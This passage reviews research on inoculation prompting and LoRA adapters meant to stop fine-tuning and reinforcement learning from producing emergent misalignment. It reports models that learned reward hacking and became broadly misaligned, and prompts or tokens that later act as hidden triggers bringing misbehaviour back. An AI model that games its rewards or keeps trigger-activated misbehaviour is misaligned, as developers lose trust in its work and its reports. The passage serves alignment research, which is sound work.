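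The main evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which examined reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its real models. Learning to hack made the model misaligned more broadly. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that inoculation prompts reduced this emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The prompts could be as simple as a statement that reward hacking was allowed. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that such general prompts worked well in the Anthropic study, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for supervised fine-tuning.

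The examples in SFT are fixed, but in reinforcement learning a prompt that permits hacking can lead the model to try more hacks and so be rewarded for more of them. Such a prompt is meant to keep hacking from turning into something worse, so a developer who wants the model to program honestly still has to fix the tests.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether using a model's own answers also prevents the hidden triggers. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write false answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned each model on each set of answers with that same instruction. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, similar or opposite instructions no longer made it misaligned. The exact training instruction still did in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's answers. In a second version, training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including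 written-out reasoning in the training data also helped but did not solve the problem. All of these experiments used SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the prompt

Several groups have since tried to keep the protection and remove the triggers. The simplest change is to leave the inoculation prompt off some of the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) assumes that the developer has a small set of clean examples, 5% of the total, that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples get an ordinary prompt, and the rest get the inoculation prompt. On average over six experiments, this preserved more of the wanted trait and made the unwanted one leak less. Using many different ordinary prompts reduced the leaks further, but using a single one increased them in one of the six experiments.

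Another idea is to replace the instruction with an artificial word that no user would type, but this may not stop ordinary prompts from bringing back the behaviour if the model also learns what the word means. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the model learns an internal label for the behaviour, and none of 1,040 typed prompts put the model into the same state as the label. The method worked on reward hacks, where ordinary prompts brought back little of the behaviour, but it failed on the tasks about greatest common divisors and toxic debates. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token in a similar way. After fine-tuning on risky advice, its model became more misaligned under every related prompt tested, though none contained the token.

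Riché and colleagues use an adapter instead of a written instruction. They first train a small LoRA adapter, an addition to the model's weights, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach and freeze this adapter and train a second one on the real data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already makes the model behave badly, training puts less pressure on the second to learn the bad behaviour. They discard the first adapter after training, so no prompt can switch it back on.

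An adapter also works for behaviour that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, every training answer was in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. The model couldn't write in the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt didn't help. With an adapter already trained on the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning to encode it. The adapter also worked for hate speech, which the model refused to write when prompted, and for a base model that followed instructions poorly.

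Control adapters behaved much like placebo prompts. One with random weights had no protective effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait had some, but much less than one trained on the relevant trait. In the three experiments where the team looked for new triggers by hand, the basic adapter left none, while inoculation prompts left many. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none for the basic adapter.

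But the basic adapter also suppresses more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts do. Two further versions learn when to apply the adapter and how strongly. These preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less and let some triggers return. Averaged over nine experiments with five families of models, the adapters offered better compromises than inoculation prompts or three other methods, but the margins of error are too wide to tell by how much.
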